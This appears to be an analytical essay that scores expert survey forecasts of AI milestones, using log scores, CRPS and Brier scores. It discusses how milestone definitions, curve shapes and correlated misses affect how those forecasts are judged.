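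To combine the answers, they fitted a gamma distribution to each person's three points and averaged the resulting probabilities for each year. A gamma distribution has only two parameters, so it usually can't pass through all three points. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) describes a respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, while the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Such errors largely disappear in the average, and Adamczewski found that other families of curves gave nearly the same combined forecast.

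The choice between the mean and the median matters more. Among respondents who gave a probability that machines could do every task within ten years, the mean was 18% and the median 10%. For the automation of every occupation, the mean was 6% and the median 0%. If every occupation were automated within ten years, the mean forecast would have a log score of 2.8 and the median forecast an infinite one.

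### Eight milestones and what happened

The eight milestones below are those for which the paper's text states a 50% date. This rule doesn't depend on what happened later, so it doesn't favour early events. But the eight overrepresent late forecasts compared with the whole survey, because the text lists only the six tasks that respondents expected to take more than ten years and the two questions about all human work.

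The probabilities in the table are based on the assumption of a constant hazard that gives a 50% chance of reaching each milestone by its published 50% date. Time runs from 15 October 2023, when most of the invitations went out, to the cut-off on 6 December 2026, a span of 3.14 years.

| Milestone | Years to a 50% chance | Chance by the cut-off | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Work out the equations that govern a virtual world | 12 | 17% | Doubtful |
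| Replicate a machine-learning study | 12 | 17% | Doubtful |
| Install the wiring in a new home | 17 | 12% | No |
| Carry out a machine-learning study and write the paper | 19 | 11% | Doubtful |
| Routinely prove publishable theorems | 22 | 9% | Doubtful |
| Do every task better and more cheaply than people | 24 | 9% | No |
| Solve a long-standing mathematical problem | 27 | 8% | Yes |
| Do every occupation better and more cheaply than people | 93 | 2% | No |

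The question about a long-standing problem gives the Millennium Prize problems as examples and requires a solution "without more input from humans". On 8 September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked proof that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow can produce infinite speeds under a smooth outside force, which solves one of those problems. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reports that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with a colleague. OpenAI denies having seen that work. If Buckmaster is right, the proof may not meet the "without more input" condition, but the scores below count the milestone as met.

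The milestone for publishable theorems is harder to score. Retraction Watch (October 2026) reports in *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* that OpenAI posted 722 mathematical manuscripts on 6 October 2026. That seems like enough to count as routine, but the milestone also requires the AI to generate the theorems it proves, and Zvi Mowshowitz (October 2026) notes in *New Math from OpenAI* that this model was given about 4,000 problems to work on.

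METR's results for long software tasks suggest that agents can replicate at least some machine-learning studies. But Epoch AI (November 2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six recent models met the standard it expects of its employees on any task drawn from its own work. Neither result shows whether an AI system could write a paper that a leading conference would accept. The virtual-world milestone is hard to score because the question doesn't specify how complicated the world must be. The question's example is rediscovering Newton's laws by experimenting with a ball, which current systems can probably do.

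There seems to be no public demonstration of a robot wiring a house. If machines can't do that, they can't do every task or every occupation.

The survey's definition of "feasible" also makes the forecasts hard to grade. A task counted as feasible once a leading lab with ample resources would need less than a year to get an AI system to do it, whether or not any lab wanted to. A public success shows that a task is feasible, but it may have become feasible long before. By this definition, the mathematical milestone could date from September 2025 or earlier. Respondents to a related survey, *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), instead forecast when milestones would be "achieved and made public", which is much easier to grade.

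### One reached milestone and one unreached

A 50% date 27 years away gives the mathematical problem a constant hazard of ln 2 / 27, or 0.0257 per year. OpenAI published the proof 2.90 years after the survey. The forecast density at that time is 0.0257 × exp(−0.0257 × 2.90) = 0.0238 per year, so the censored log score is −ln 0.0238, or 3.74.

The threshold-weighted CRPS integrates F(s)² until the proof, which gives 0.005 years because respondents gave little probability to an early solution. For the remaining 0.24 years, it integrates S(s)², whose value is about 0.86. The total is 0.005 + 0.24 × 0.86, or about 0.21 years.

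Machines that can do every task had not arrived by the cut-off. The forecast gave this outcome a probability of 2^(−3.14/24), or 91.3%, so its censored log score is 0.09. Its threshold-weighted CRPS is 0.008 years, or about three days.

We can check the assumption of a constant hazard against the published curve for this question. The curve gives a 10% chance by 2027, and Adamczewski reads 20% by 2031 and 80% by 2110 from it. A constant hazard gives 11%, 21% and 92% for the same years. It therefore approximates the curve well for the first decade but poorly in the far future, and the far-future error doesn't affect these scores.

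### The total depends on the doubtful cases

A natural comparison is with a forecaster who halved each of the eight waiting times. The survey's two wordings also differed by a factor of two.

| Sum over eight milestones | Log score, survey | Log score, twice as soon | CRPS, survey | CRPS, twice as soon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mathematical problem met | 4.56 | 4.75 | 0.32 years | 0.58 years |
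| Four doubtful milestones also met, all in September 2026 | 16.98 | 14.37 | 1.03 years | 1.08 years |
| The same five met a year earlier | 16.77 | 13.95 | 5.08 years | 4.27 years |

The survey forecasts implied an expected total of 0.84 milestones met by the cut-off, out of eight. If only one was met, the survey forecasts were almost exactly right on average and score better than the faster forecast. If five were met, they were far too slow, and the data are about 14 times as likely under the faster forecast (treating the milestones as independent). Each milestone counted as met raises the faster forecast's relative log score by ln 2, or 0.69, while its higher hazards lower that score by about 0.9 in total. The faster forecast therefore scores better once two milestones count as met, so a single doubtful case can reverse the ranking.

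The CRPS behaves differently because it depends heavily on the date. If all five milestones were met in September 2026, the penalty for expecting them later has accumulated for only three months. Dating them a year earlier, as the definition of "feasible" allows, gives the faster forecast the better CRPS too.

The shape of the distributions is the other approximation. The table below keeps the published 50% dates but uses Weibull curves whose hazards fall (shape 0.7) or rise (shape 1.5) over time.

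| Lead in total log score | Falling hazard | Constant hazard | Rising hazard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the mathematical problem met | Survey, by 0.46 | Survey, by 0.20 | Twice as soon, by 0.33 |
| Four doubtful milestones also met | Twice as soon, by 1.5 | Twice as soon, by 2.6 | Twice as soon, by 4.5 |

With one milestone met, even the sign of the result depends on how the grader fills in the missing parts of the forecast curves. A future survey could avoid this by publishing each combined forecast year by year.

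Only two of the eight questions can be compared directly with the 2022 wave of the same survey, because the others were new in 2023 or have no 2022 dates in the text. The 2022 wave put the 50% date for all tasks at 2060, compared with 2047 in the 2023 wave, and the date for all occupations at 2164, compared with 2116. Neither event has happened, so the 2022 forecasts score better because their dates are later, but only by 0.04 in total. This is almost no evidence for one wave over the other, because both combined forecasts gave each event less than a 10% chance of happening by the cut-off.

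### The 2016 survey after six and a half years

Forecasts from an earlier wave, in 2016, have had more time to resolve. Levermore (2023) graded those for 32 tasks in February 2023, using the median answers for the 10%, 50% and 90% dates. He judged that 10 tasks had been met, with a 90% interval of 7 to 15, and estimated that the experts had expected about 9. The experts' Brier score was 0.21. Multiplying all waiting times by 1.5 worsened it to about 0.27, and dividing them by 1.5 worsened it to 0.29. Levermore concluded that the experts had done fairly well.

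Levermore calculated these scores coarsely, rounding each forecast to 10%, 50% or 90%. A task with a 10% chance within three years and a 50% chance within seven therefore counted as 10% at the grading date, 5.5 years after the survey. (He allowed a year for the definition of "feasible".) Linear interpolation between the three points gives that task 35% instead. With interpolation over all 32 tasks, the experts score 0.22, the slower forecast 0.23 and the faster one about 0.25, so the experts' own dates are still best, but by a much smaller margin than with rounding.

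A simpler benchmark, which gives every task the interpolated forecasts' average of 29%, also scores 0.22. The experts could tell the tasks apart to some extent, since they gave an average of 37% to those that Levermore counted as met and 25% to the others. But their probabilities varied more than this modest ability justified, which cancelled the benefit. The survey was therefore about right on the overall pace up to 2023 but not much help in predicting which tasks would come first.

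A new grading would be more informative than Levermore's because the experts' 50% dates had passed for 28 of the 32 tasks by August 2026, compared with 8 when Levermore graded them. It would also test whether respondents in the following survey wave were right to change their forecasts. In the journal version of their paper, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues compare forecasts for 18 tasks with the 2016 results and find that 15 had moved later.

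### Thirty milestones can be worth two

Even with perfect data on every milestone, the total might prove little. AI milestones share causes such as computing power, investment and new training methods, so a forecaster who is too slow on one will often be too slow on many. The formula for the effective number of independent loans applies here too. With 30 milestones and a correlation of 0.5 between their score differences, it gives

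30 / (1 + 29 × 0.5) = 1.9.

If the correlation is 0.5, the eight milestones above would be equivalent to 1.8 independent cases, and a thousand would be equivalent to only 2. Forecast A in the running example needed about 15 independent cases before its expected lead over B reached two standard errors, so no number of milestones from one period would be enough at that correlation.

The correlation of 0.5 is an assumption. If it were 0.1, 30 milestones would be worth about 8 independent ones. Data from a single period can't show what the correlation is, because a forecaster who always underestimates progress and one who was unlucky with a single surge produce the same misses. Telling them apart requires several periods that don't overlap, and the three survey waves since 2016 provide very few.

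A shared cause, such as a general surge in investment, should bring most milestones forward, so their order is more informative than their dates. Respondents expected the mathematical problem to take the longest of the six tasks. Their forecasts implied about a 10% chance that it would come first, assuming independent and constant hazards. If it did come first, that would be mild evidence that respondents underestimated progress in mathematics relative to other fields. There would be no such evidence if any of the doubtful tasks had already become feasible.

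### What a shared miss says about the forecaster

A critic might reply that shared misses are the most useful kind. If a forecaster dates 20 milestones too late for the same reason, that reason is probably a mistaken view of how AI progresses, which also shapes their forecasts for 2040. The misses may amount to only one or two independent observations, but they are evidence about that view, which is what we most want to assess.

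LEAP is a panel of AI scientists, economists and experienced forecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the panel's median expert predicted a best score of 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030 on a set of very hard programming problems. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33% on one version of the test. The problems change over time, so the comparison isn't exact, but a four-year gap suggests that the experts underestimated the pace of progress and weren't just unlucky on one benchmark.

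Being wrong about several milestones together should count more against a forecaster who thought that result less likely, but separate forecasts for each milestone don't show how likely the forecaster thought it was. Suppose two forecasters both give each of eight milestones a 16% chance of happening by a deadline. One treats the milestones as independent. The other thinks there is a 20% chance of a surge in progress, which would give each milestone a 60% chance, and that each has a 5% chance otherwise. If five of the eight happen, the first forecaster had given that result a probability of 0.35% and the second 5.6%, 16 times as much, but their scores on the individual milestones are identical.

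The second forecaster also learns more from the result. After five milestones occur, this forecaster is almost certain that there is a surge, and raises the chance of the next similar milestone from 16% to about 60%. Shared misses can therefore be a strong reason to change a forecast even when they are only weak evidence that the forecaster had poor judgement. The same is true for a lender who gave a recession a one-in-six chance and then saw one.

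Surveys could collect the missing information by asking one more question, such as how likely it is that at least five of the eight milestones will be met by a given date. Researchers could also ask for separate forecasts for different outcomes of a shared cause, such as whether spending on computing doubles in the next two years. Graders could then score only the forecast for the outcome that occurred, which would help separate errors about AI from errors about investment.
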